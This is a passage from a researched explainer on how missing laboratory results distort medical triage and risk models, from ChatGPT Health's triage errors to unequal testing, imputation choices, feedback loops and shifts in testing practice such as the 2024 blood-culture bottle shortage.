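Including objective findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, with most of the gain in less urgent cases. Without findings, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor for nearly all the patients who could have stayed at home, so it does not seem to have treated their missing results as normal.

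In emergencies, advice was not urgent enough slightly more often with findings than without, the reverse of the earlier pattern, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.62). The headline figure of 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The asthma advice was not urgent enough in 13 of 16 responses with findings and 15 of 16 without. For ketoacidosis, the counts were 5 of 16 with findings and 0 of 16 without.

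These data do not support blaming the missed emergencies on missing results. In all five ketoacidosis errors, ChatGPT Health had blood results that met the diagnostic criteria. Its explanations cited reassuring facts, such as normal creatinine or the patient's ability to sip fluid. In the asthma case, they repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. The researchers suggest that the model may overweight normal values in an emergency.

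Normal test results also had an erratic effect on a safety feature, a banner with a crisis line. In one scenario, a patient had thought about suicide and identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, and in none when it contained normal results. But in another scenario the banner appeared more often with results than without, and the team found no consistent pattern across seven scenarios.

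### Doubts about the test

In the published peer review of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one reviewer noted that clinicians had written the cases and that nobody had checked whether they resembled messages from real patients. Another criticised the forced choice between four triage levels and the small number of emergency cases.

In response, the team tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the share of emergencies in which the advice was not urgent enough from 52% to 17%. The reviewer replied that the model seemed to do better than the paper had first suggested, and pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed the advice, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests.

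The researchers argue that their error rates are probably a lower bound because real patients give less complete information. Their results do not clearly support this for emergencies, where cases with less information produced slightly fewer errors. Real messages could still lead to more errors for other reasons, for example if patients leave out an important symptom.

The prompt also limits what the study can show about missing information. ChatGPT Health's instructions were to use only what was in the message and to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask questions. The version without findings still opened with a question about what "these results" might mean, although it included no results.

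OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower made a similar objection, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that the product asks the right questions.

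### Asking for missing information or assuming it is normal

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They used the original prompt and also had the cases rewritten in a patient's style with the same facts. The models either chose one of the four levels or answered freely. Two language models then assigned each free answer to a level.

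| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies with advice that was not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed levels | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Fixed levels | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |

These figures cover the same four emergency cases as the 52%, but without the 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health had made one error across the four cases when given the matching version of each.

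Free text also made missing results matter more. About 5% of the ratings were below the acceptable range in patient-style cases with objective findings, compared with about 14% in those without. In the ketoacidosis case, all 12 free-text answers sent the patient to the emergency department when laboratory results were included. When the results were left out, one rating model counted only 3 of the 12 answers as doing so, and the other counted 6.

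The other answers said the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and did not assume that the patient's blood was normal. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient could not check them. The rating models rated this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", because their instructions were to rate the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached. When the same models had to choose a level for the same message, all 12 answers were "emergency department".

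Of the 720 free-text answers to the patient-style cases, 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have. At least one direct question appeared in 37% of the answers, and in 9% the model requested a measurement before deciding. Questions appeared in 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 17% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted these by searching for keywords, so the figures are approximate. A low rate of questions is not necessarily a fault, since some cases already contained everything the model needed.

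A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor substitute for asking about missing information. In the ChatGPT Health study, average confidence was 79.3% for correct advice and 76.1% for wrong advice, and the difference disappeared once the researchers compared responses to the same case. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies for which their advice was not urgent enough. The messages in that study contained all the necessary facts, so it does not directly test missing information, but a user could not have recognised the errors from the confidence ratings.

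All these experiments stop after the model's first answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receive prewritten answers. Such a test could include a patient who cannot measure what the model asks about. Advice to go to the emergency department if glucose is above 250 gives that patient no instruction, and they may well stay at home. Adding "or if you cannot check" would direct them to the emergency department too.

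## How scarce tests and scarce treatment places make the error systematic

Some patients are more likely than others to have missing tests, so reading a missing test as normal causes errors that affect those patients more often. A clinic without a laboratory leaves everyone it serves untested, and even in well-equipped hospitals, patients with similar records differ in their chance of being tested. When treatment places are also limited, a patient whom the software ranks low because of a missing test may get no place.

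### Different testing rates for matched patients

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White adults in the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals. The records covered 336,824 visits in Boston from 2011 to 2019 and 541,310 visits in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from 2015 to 2022.

In Boston, 69.6% of White patients had a blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients. This raw difference shows little about how clinicians treat similar patients, because at both hospitals the median White patient was nine years older than the median Black patient, and nurses had on average rated White patients as more urgent. The researchers therefore paired each visit by a Black patient with a visit to the same hospital by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score.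 They dropped every visit without an exact match, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

The table gives the testing rate of White patients minus that of Black patients after matching, in percentage points:

| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel (salts, glucose and kidney function) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 0.9 | 0.7 |
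| Troponin | −2.1 | −2.2 |

All of these differences are small but statistically significant, and they are similar at two hospitals that have no obvious reason to share habits. The difference in blood cultures matters most for sepsis models, because their labels often require a culture. In Boston, 10.3% of the matched White patients had a culture, compared with 9.5% of the matched Black patients, or roughly 400 fewer cultures over 47,160 visits. Nobody knows how many of those 400 patients had sepsis and are therefore mislabeled.

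Troponin testing showed the opposite pattern, so a model that learned to detect heart damage from troponin results might miss more cases among White patients than among Black patients. Unequal testing therefore doesn't necessarily harm the same group for every condition.

The study cannot show why the rates differ. Nurses may give Black patients less urgent triage scores for the same illness, and matching on the score would then hide part of the difference, but the results were similar when Chang and colleagues left the score out. Admission to hospital explains some of the difference. Black patients were less likely to be admitted even after matching (35.0% against 37.7% in Boston), and some gaps narrowed when the researchers looked separately at admitted and discharged patients. But the decision to admit may be unequal too. Doctors may also have known about other illnesses that the matching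 did not account for.

The study also cannot show whether Black patients had too few blood counts or White patients had too many. The results show disparate censorship among broadly similar patients. But undertesting, strictly defined, means less testing at equal risk, and age, sex, complaint and triage score measure risk only roughly.

### Clinics and hospitals without the test

Differences of one or two points within an emergency department are much smaller than differences between places. *Availability of essential diagnostics in ten low-income and middle-income countries* (Yadav, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used national surveys of 8,512 health facilities from 2004 to 2018. A test counted as available if the facility reported doing it on site and the surveyor saw working equipment, or if the facility had records of sending samples elsewhere.

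| Type of facility | Median availability of the expected tests |
|---|---|
| Basic primary care (no doctors or nurses) | 19.1% |
| Advanced primary care | 49.2% |
| Hospital | 68.4% |

Hospitals did better, even though Yadav and colleagues assessed them against a longer list that included chemistry analysers and CT scanners. Basic chemistry, which measures the creatinine and bilirubin needed for sepsis labels, was among the tests that only 46% to 62% of hospitals could offer.

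Sending samples away hardly helped. The median share of facilities that relied on it for basic chemistry was 1.6%.

Test availability also varied with income and population density. In primary care, the share of facilities with tests available was about 2 percentage points higher in a country with 10% higher income per person, but hospitals showed no clear link with income. Basic primary care facilities in densely populated regions had more tests than those in sparsely populated regions of the same country. Across all types of facility, median availability ranged from 14.9% in Bangladesh to 89.6% in Namibia.

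When a survey field was blank, Yadav and colleagues assumed that the facility did not offer the test. In an earlier study of the same surveys, 36% of the diagnostic fields were blank, so true availability could be higher than they estimated. The surveys are also old, and overall availability rose between surveys in all four countries that had two.

Access to tests can differ less between town and country than between primary care and hospitals. *Preparedness of primary health care facilities* compared 33 rural and 33 urban facilities in Osun State, Nigeria. It found a glucose meter in 33.3% of the rural facilities and 45.5% of the urban ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only two of the urban facilities and none of the rural ones could measure creatinine. Even for HIV, which has attracted a great deal of outside funding, *Laboratory test availability and user fees in routine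 HIV care* reports that only half of the clinics it surveyed across 42 countries could measure viral load on site. Some clinics charged patients for the tests they had.

Official lists of services can hide a shortage of tests. *The “ready-to-hand” test* describes a 2019 survey of all 40 community health centres in the Western Area of Sierra Leone. Each centre officially provides laboratory services, but only nine had both a designated laboratory space and a permanent technician. Software that relied on the official list would treat a missing result from any of the 40 as a clinician's decision that the patient didn't need the test.

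In such places the blanks tell a model where the patient lives, and very little about the patient's health.

### Heart-attack tests for the wrong patients

High-risk patients can also go untested in a hospital with plenty of tests. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked US hospital to see whether doctors sent the right patients for a stress test, which checks the heart under strain, or for cardiac catheterisation. A patient's chance of being tested did not depend on how many tests the hospital had done in the preceding hours, so a shortage of testing slots does not seem to have influenced these decisions.

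The researchers trained a model to predict which tested patients would later have a stent or bypass surgery, using 16,405 facts on file when the patient arrived. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions and found that doctors both overtested and undertested. Of the tests that doctors ordered, 62% cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved. But doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group.

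Doctors can see and hear things that are not in the model's data, so the second figure does not prove that they were wrong. The model greatly overestimated the risk of untested patients. Its scores implied 2,738 positive tests among the untested high-risk patients, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found by testing. When the researchers added ECG tracings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. For these patients, the lack of a test was evidence of lower risk.

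Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients afterwards. They left out those who were 80 or older, very ill or already showing signs of heart damage. Of the rest, 1.1% died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days. That is below the 2% at which clinical guidelines suggest considering a test, so most decisions not to test look sound. But in the riskiest group, which made up 0.15% of the untested, the rate was 15.6%. A model given only the fact that patients in this group were untested would assign them the average risk of 1.1%.

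A doctor who suspects a heart attack will order an ECG even for a patient too frail for treatment. Among high-risk patients who had neither the test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a cardiac event, still more than twice the guideline figure. This suggests that doctors did not recognise the danger, rather than that they recognised it and decided the patients were too frail to treat.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing shifts, because some triage teams send more patients for testing than others and patients do not choose which team is on duty. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to the health of patients as a whole, but among those at highest predicted risk it was associated with a one-year death rate about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third, lower. The teams may have differed in other ways, since this was not a randomised trial, but a generally better team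 should have helped low-risk patients too, and they did not benefit.

The doctors' errors also followed a pattern. The formula that best matched their decisions used 49 variables, while predicting the actual test results took 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to striking symptoms, especially chest pain. If they judge by a short list of signs, they will tend to overlook the same kinds of patient, and the records used to train a model will contain few confirmed cases among those patients.

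Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that under low-testing regimes, doctors test fewer low-risk patients but also fewer high-risk ones, so the cuts do not fall only on wasteful tests.

### How the choice of fill-in value moves a whole group

When one group has more missing test results than another, the method used to fill them in can change how the groups rank against each other. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods, including two that use averages. One fills in the average result of all tested patients, and the other uses the average of tested patients in the same group. The second seems fairer because it allows for differences between groups.

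Whether it is more accurate depends on values nobody has measured. If every blank in a group gets the same number, the average squared error is:

error = (fill-in value − average of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

Suppose measured lactates average 3.0 in one group and 2.0 across all patients. If clinicians skipped the test in group members who looked well, the group's missing values might average 1.0. Filling them in with the group average would then be wrong by 2.0, and with the overall average by only 1.0. If the tests were missed because the laboratory was closed at random hours, the missing values would also average about 3.0, and the group average would be right. The group average is the better choice only if the missing values average more than 2.5, and no one can tell from the recorded data whether they do, because the data are identical in both cases.

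Jeanselme and colleagues simulated a majority of 100,000 people and a minority of 1,000. They first deleted half of the minority's values for one input at random, to imitate poor access to care. Filling the gaps with the group average instead of the overall average raised the minority's AUC from 0.679 to 0.872. When the deletions instead depended on another recorded input, as they might under a testing guideline written with the majority in mind, the same switch lowered the minority's AUC from 0.785 to 0.753. The AUC for the whole population stayed above 0.99 throughout, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed both changes.

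They then tried the methods on the records of 36,296 intensive care patients, with 67 laboratory tests as inputs. The outcome was death in the following week, so any difference between groups was unlikely to come from missing labels. The researchers assumed the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest scores, and counted the deaths among the other 70%.

| Blanks filled with | Deaths missed, Black patients | Deaths missed, other patients | AUC, all patients |
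|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients | 27.1% | 36.6% | 0.745 |
| Average of the patient's own group | 45.8% | 35.0% | 0.744 |

The two models look equally good overall, but the one using the seemingly fairer method missed far more of the Black patients who died. Even with missingness indicators added, it missed 45.9% of them, compared with 22.4% for the other model.

These percentages are uncertain. The test set held only about 3,600 patients, and the standard deviation of the figures for Black patients is about 8 percentage points. The harm also sometimes fell on the more advantaged group. When the researchers used separate averages for privately and publicly insured patients, the share of deaths missed rose from 43.7% to 59.6% among the privately insured and fell slightly among the publicly insured.

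The AUC among Black patients barely changed, from 0.807 to 0.802. The model ranked Black patients against each other about as well as before, so the extra misses were probably Black patients who were going to die and whom the model now ranked lower relative to everyone else. When treatment places are limited, a drop in rank is enough for a patient to lose their place.

### One hundred places for two sites

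In an invented example, a health service has 100 places in a treatment programme and 1,000 patients at two sites. Site A has a laboratory and has tested all 800 of its patients, of whom 80 are at high risk. Site B has no laboratory and 200 patients, of whom 20 are at high risk.

Suppose the model works perfectly wherever it has a test result, so it ranks the 80 high-risk patients at site A first. It treats the missing results from site B as normal and ranks all 200 patients there last.

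| | Site A | Site B | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| High-risk patients | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Places received | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| High-risk patients with a place | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The programme had exactly enough places for all 100 high-risk patients, but it gave 20 of them to low-risk patients at site A and missed every high-risk patient at site B. Its overall sensitivity of 80% and its AUC of 0.82 (counting ties as half) would still look respectable in a published evaluation.

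A hospital that is missing cases would normally lower the threshold for flagging patients. This helps when the hospital can expand the follow-up, as it can with phone calls. Here there are only 100 treatment places, so a lower threshold only makes the waiting list longer. Staff fill the places from the top of the list, and the top 100 patients are the same whether the software flags 100 patients or 500. The first patient from site B is number 801, so even 800 places would not be enough to treat anyone from that site.

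Staff could lower the threshold until everyone is flagged and then fill the places in order of arrival. Site B would get its share, about 20 places, but the programme would reach only about 10 high-risk patients in total, instead of 80.

Changing the fill-in value works a little better. If the software gives untested patients the average risk of tested ones, site B's patients rank below the 80 high-risk patients at site A but above the 720 others, and the last 20 places go to site B. But the records don't show which 20 of site B's 200 patients need them. If the places were assigned at random, they would reach about two high-risk patients, and overall sensitivity would rise from 80% to 82%. Site B lacks information as well as places, and extra places do little good until someone can identify its high-risk patients.

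In practice, other inputs such as vital signs would move some of site B's patients up the list. The example also assumes that patients at both sites compete for the same places. If site B had its own 20 places, at least its patients would not lose them to low-risk patients at site A.

### From a low score to no test, and back

The results of one round of triage can become the training data for the next. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens describe a loop that starts when one group gets fewer tests. The record then contains fewer of that group's cases, so a model trained on it underestimates the group's risk, and clinicians who act on the scores test the group even less. When developers retrain the model, they use a record with even fewer of the group's cases. Untested patients also have fewer past results on file at their next visit, so data goes missing from the model's inputs as well as its labels.

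The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some patients have fewer tests than others | Observed in hospital records and facility surveys |
| Untested patients with the condition count as healthy | Follows from the labelling rule, but the number of such patients is unknown |
| The model gives similar patients scores that are too low | Shown by simulation and by mathematics |
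| A low score leads to fewer tests | Argued, but not observed in any of these studies |
| Retraining lowers the scores further | Argued, but not observed in any of these studies |

The fourth step is the least certain, because a clinician can ignore a low score and most alert systems do nothing when the score is low. Where tests are scarce, such a system could still reduce testing of patients without alerts, because each test that follows an alert leaves one fewer for them.

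Some indirect evidence supports this. At the hospital that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, a high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on the shifts that tested least. The researchers attribute the variation to the triage team, which passes its impressions of the patient on to the doctor. If a nurse's impression can change whether a patient is tested, a risk score on the screen probably can too, though its effect could be larger or smaller.

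Even if low scores do reduce testing, the loop need not spiral. Suppose that two districts, North and South, have 1,000 patients each and a true risk of 10%. Together they have 1,000 tests a year. In the first year staff test 600 people in North and 400 in South, chosen at random within each district, and find 60 and 40 cases. A model that counts everyone else as healthy learns risks of 6% and 4%. What happens next depends on how staff use those scores:

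| How staff share out the second year's tests | Tests in North and South | Scores after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 500 and 500 | 5% and 5% |
| In proportion to the scores | 600 and 400 | 6% and 4% |
| By moving 100 tests to the district with the higher score | 700 and 300 | 7% and 3% |
| Highest score first | 1,000 and 0 | 10% and 0% |

The true risk is 10% in both districts throughout. If staff share the tests in proportion to the scores, the gap in scores stays the same, and each year's data seem to confirm it. If they move 100 tests a year out of South, it has none left by the fifth year. If they test the highest scores first, South loses all its tests at once, and the model then scores the risk there as 0%. Retraining on both years together would slow this, giving scores of 8% in the other district and 2% in South instead of 10% and 0%.

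The danger is therefore greatest when staff work strictly down a ranked list, and shortages encourage them to do so. The danger also depends on retraining. A model that nobody updates keeps its original errors but doesn't learn new ones, whereas the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model could learn local testing habits because each health system trains it on its own patients.

Some diseases limit the loop because patients who become ill enough will reach a hospital and be tested there. If 30 of South's 100 cases were found this way, the model would learn a risk of 3% for the district instead of 0%. Those 30 patients would be diagnosed only after they had deteriorated, and the score would still be less than a third of the true risk.

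## What happens when testing practice changes

A model can learn correctly what a blank means at one hospital and still misjudge patients at another, or at the same hospital a year later. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, call this problem missingness shift. In their definition the patients stay the same, and only the pattern of missing values changes between training and use:

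P_train(X, Y) = P_use(X, Y), but P_train(M | X, Y) ≠ P_use(M | X, Y)

Here X is the patient's true values, whether or not anyone recorded them, Y is the outcome, and M shows which values are missing.

Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the records of a regional US health provider. Of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, only 40.5% had a tag showing they were vaccinated, although 75.7% to 90.3% of adults in the region had had at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and nobody told the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the share of tagged patients would rise suddenly even though nobody's health had changed. A model trained on the old records would have learned what "no tag" meant when untagged patients were a mix of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and would apply that to untagged patients who were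 now mostly unvaccinated.

A missingness indicator solves the problem in some cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the record shows which values are missing, and the blanks are random or depend only on data recorded for everyone, the best prediction for a given record stays the same when testing practice changes. The proof does not cover blanks that depend on a clinician's unrecorded impression of the patient, and such blanks are common in triage.

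A model with no indicator for missing values can fail when testing practice changes, even if the blanks are random. Suppose two fields hold the same measurement, and the training hospital nearly always fills in only the second. A linear model will put all its weight on that field. At a hospital that nearly always fills in only the first, the model will do no better than predicting the average for every patient.

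### New sites, new rules and the model's own influence

The invented clinic without a laboratory, where untested patients had a risk of 10% and a score of 2.8%, is an example of a shift caused by moving a model to another site. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) warns that a model that depends heavily on one test could become unsafe at a hospital where that test is uncommon. The paper proposes estimating the danger from existing data by finding the patients for whom the model would do worst if test ordering changed but the patient population did not. This works only for situations that occur in the data, so records from a hospital where every patient could get the test can't be used to estimate how the model would do at a hospital where nobody can.

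A change in guidelines or supplies can have the same effect at a single hospital. Gao and colleagues found that one of their inputs, ciclosporin, was rarely ordered at the Leuven hospital after 2017, which left the field mostly blank.

The invented sepsis formula from the section on hospital alerts gave a patient with a fast pulse a risk of 3.6%, which rose to 12% once a doctor ordered a lactate test. Suppose the hospital now tells nurses to order lactate for every patient with a fast pulse. All these patients then score 12%, above the 10% threshold, before any result arrives. The order no longer shows that a doctor was worried, only that the patient has a fast pulse, which the formula has already counted.

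The model can also change which tests clinicians order. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls this "the curse of knowing". Many patients in general practice have no cholesterol result, probably because their doctor thought their risk was too low to need one, so a model can treat a missing result as a sign of low risk. But a doctor who learns that cholesterol helps to predict heart disease may start measuring it in patients she would previously have left untested. A missing result then no longer indicates the same risk as it did in the training data. Unlike the retraining loop described earlier, this can happen even if the model is never updated.

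Groenwold expects the effect to be stronger for a score chart, which lists its inputs, than for software that flags patients without showing why. Groenwold argues this from how doctors are likely to behave, without having observed what they did.

### Groenwold's simulation

Groenwold generated data for 20,000 imaginary patients to see how much such a change could matter. Each had two risk factors, P and U, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. P is a test result that may be missing. U is never in the record, like a doctor's impression of how ill the patient looks. Both affect the outcome and the chance that P is missing:

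chance of the outcome = 1 / (1 + e^−(−5 + 3P + 5U))

chance that P is missing = 1 / (1 + e^−(3 − 2P − 2U − 4PU))

A patient with 0.2 on both factors has a 3% risk of the outcome and an 88% chance of having no test result. For a patient with 0.8 on both, the risk is 80% and the chance of having no result is 6%. Overall, about 34% of the patients had the outcome and about half had no result. Among those without a result, about 20% had the outcome.

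Groenwold fitted a logistic regression that used P and a missingness indicator, then applied it to 20,000 new patients under four testing policies. The patients' risks followed the same formula each time. The table shows the version that filled blanks with zero:

| Testing among the new patients | AUC | Average error in predicted risk | Calibration-in-the-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 points | 0.019 |
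| Everyone tested | 0.663 | +10.4 points | −0.467 |
| A random half tested | 0.541 | −2.4 points | 0.119 |
| Nobody tested | 0.500 | −15.1 points | 0.782 |

Calibration-in-the-large is the constant that, added to every predicted log-odds, makes the average prediction match the observed frequency. A negative value means the predictions are too high on average.

While testing practice stayed the same, the model did better than one that Groenwold trained and tested on complete data (AUC 0.663), because a missing result gave the model some information about U that the value of P alone could not provide. When everyone had the test, the model lost this information and its AUC fell to 0.663.

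### More testing raises the scores, less testing lowers them

Testing everyone made the model overestimate risk. It had learned the link between P and the outcome only from tested patients, who tended to have a high U. When everyone had the test, it scored patients with a low U as if a doctor had been worried about them too. The correction of −0.467 means that their predicted odds were about 1.6 times too high.

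In *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) expect the same error with troponin. Doctors commonly measure it only when they think a heart attack is probable. A model that ignores this would probably predict too many heart attacks at a hospital that measures troponin more routinely.

When nobody was tested, the effect was the opposite. The model gave every patient the score of about 20% that untested patients had received in training, although 34% of all patients would have the outcome. The predicted odds should have been about 2.2 times as high. Underestimating risk is the dangerous error in triage, and one would expect it when a laboratory closes or a model moves to a clinic that never had one.

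When a random half of patients had the test, tested patients' scores were too high and untested patients' scores were too low. These errors nearly cancelled out in the average, but the AUC fell to 0.541 because ill patients without a result ranked below healthy patients with one.

Groenwold's results also seem to favour multiple imputation without an indicator. Its AUC was only 0.622 with testing unchanged and 0.663 when a random half had the test, but a triage tool could not achieve the second figure. Groenwold estimated the missing results using the outcome, the only other variable in the simulated record, and in triage the outcome has not happened yet. The comparison is fairer when everyone has the test, because there are no missing results to estimate. In that case, the model trained with multiple imputation underestimated risk by 4.2 points, compared with 10.4 points for the model with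 an indicator.

The size of these errors depends on Groenwold's choices. Half the test results were missing, and the unrecorded factor affected the outcome more than the test result did. The errors would probably be smaller with more recorded inputs or fewer missing results.

### The blood-culture bottle shortage of 2024

In June 2024 Becton Dickinson, a major manufacturer of blood-culture systems, announced a shortage of blood-culture bottles. The company expected to supply only half the usual number (Hudson, Rodriguez Nava and colleagues, 2025, *Effective mitigation of blood culture bottle shortage with diagnostic stewardship interventions*). The US Food and Drug Administration added the bottles to its list of device shortages in July, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a health advisory soon afterwards (Inglis, 2024, *Marginal Notes, July 2024. Taken for Granted*).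 Both agencies recommended measures to save the bottles for the patients at highest risk (*Lessons learned from a diagnostic stewardship intervention*).

Hospitals changed their ordering quickly. *Rapid Diagnostic Stewardship and Blood Culture Use in a Pediatric Medical Center* describes one that added restrictions to its electronic ordering system. Blood cultures fell by 24.1% in the emergency department and by 45.8% among inpatients. Relatively more of the remaining cultures came from the emergency department, intensive care and the cancer unit than from ordinary wards. Deaths from suspected septic shock, readmissions and length of stay did not change significantly. *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship* likewise reports that a memorandum and an on-screen advisory were followed by fewer cultures and no increase in sepsis-related mortality.

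These studies counted cultures and patient outcomes, not risk scores, so the effect on a triage model is an inference. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients and a model whose only input is whether staff took a culture. Before the shortage, staff take cultures from 200 patients, 40 of whom have a serious infection. Among the 800 patients without a culture, 8 have a serious infection. The hospital then halves its cultures by no longer testing the 100 patients staff are less worried about, 10 of whom have a serious infection.

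| | Model's score | True risk before | True risk during the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a culture | 20% | 20% (40 of 200) | 30% (30 of 100) |
| Patients without a culture | 1% | 1% (8 of 800) | 2% (18 of 900) |

The true risk rises in both groups, even though nobody's health has changed. The 100 patients who no longer get a culture are healthier than those who still do, but sicker than those who never got one. The model therefore underestimates risk in both groups and predicts 29 infections instead of 48. The error is worst for the 100 patients, whose scores drop from 20% to 1% while their true risk is 10%.

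At the paediatric centre, the share of cultures that were positive rose only slightly, possibly by chance. Staff there may have separated high-risk from low-risk patients less sharply than in the example. If the share hardly rose while inpatient cultures fell by almost half, the number of positive cultures must also have fallen by almost half. Some of the lost positives were probably repeat cultures from patients with a known infection. Any others would have been unrecorded infections, which sepsis labels that require a culture would miss.

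The shortage could also lower the quality of the results that were recorded. *Diagnostic disruption during a blood culture bottle shortage* reports that staff at a hospital in Rajasthan switched to other collection methods that did not fit their automated instruments, and diagnostic performance declined. A negative culture from those months is weaker evidence that a patient had no infection.

### A decade of change at one hospital

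Slower changes in testing can also shift the labels. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied about 50,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first 10 hours of a stay over that period. Screens for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell by 86% between the first and last three years, and blood cultures fell by 16%. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Yang and colleagues link the two changes because the definition of sepsis they used depends on when staff take samples. A model trained on the early years would therefore have learned to predict an event that the hospital later recorded at a different time.

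Yang and colleagues also trained sepsis models on data from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years. They could not get the commercial products, so they built their own versions using the inputs that Epic and another vendor, Dascena, had published. A neural network with Epic's inputs fell from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525. Most of that loss came from a change in diagnosis codes, not from laboratory tests. In October 2015 the hospital adopted a new coding system, whose codes were not in the model's training data. When the researchers retrained the network without diagnosis codes, its AUC fell only from 0.716 to 0.671.

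The change of codes resembles a missingness shift without an indicator. The old model would have treated a patient whose diabetes had a new code as a patient without diabetes. But the change of codes cannot explain the whole loss, because a logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the diagnosis codes. A network with Dascena's inputs, six vital signs and age, lost only 0.016. Nurses measure vital signs in nearly everyone, so the meaning of those measurements probably depends less on who decides to test.

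### Evidence from other hospitals and patient groups

Missingness indicators can still help when a model is used in a different hospital system. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, trained neural networks to recognise sepsis in one US hospital system's intensive care records and tested them in another's. In the second system, the AUC was 0.907 with indicators and 0.889 without, and calibration was also better with them.

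That model used data from each patient's entire stay, which could include tests that doctors ordered after they suspected sepsis. Singh and colleagues also had the model predict sepsis every hour using only the data available by then, which is much closer to triage. The indicators did not improve the AUC in this setting, where it was 0.757 with them and 0.766 without. They led to earlier detection but also to more false alarms.

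The benefit also varied by patient group. In a separate dataset from one hospital, indicators improved the prediction of death for patients over 55, by 0.008 to 0.015 in AUC. They slightly worsened it for patients aged 35 or under and 45 to 55, and made almost no difference in the coronary care unit. These groups were small, so the losses could be due to chance. In the second hospital system, indicators did not worsen sepsis prediction for any age group, and they improved it most for patients aged 65 to 75 (from 0.877 to 0.917).

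*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also found no loss of performance from splitting sepsis data by hospital. This support is only partly independent because the data came from the same public competition, the 2019 PhysioNet Challenge. But when the competition's organisers tested the entries on a third hospital system, whose data the teams had never seen, scores dropped substantially. According to Singh and colleagues, they dropped more for models with elaborate missingness features than for those with simple indicators or none.

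The two hospital systems whose data were public may simply have had similar testing habits. Singh and colleagues also left out one measurement, carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, because only the second system recorded it. That was reasonable, but it removed the clearest known difference in practice between the two. All three systems were American, and their intensive care units could presumably run the usual tests, so none of this evidence covers a move to a clinic without a laboratory.

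### Whether to use the blank or ignore it

Developers who expect testing to change could train a model to ignore which values are missing. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two probabilities that a model can aim for:

- P(Y | recorded values, M), the risk of patients with the same recorded values and the same blanks
- P(Y | recorded values), the risk of patients with the same recorded values, whether or not anyone measured the rest

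The first probability uses more information, so it is at least as accurate while testing stays the same. The second does not change when testing does, but developers often cannot estimate it when missing results depend on things nobody recorded. To learn the risk at a lactate of 4, they would need to know what happened to every patient with that level, including those whose lactate nobody measured. Catoire and colleagues simulated three situations in which missing results carried information about the outcome, and multiple imputation came close to the second probability in only one of them.

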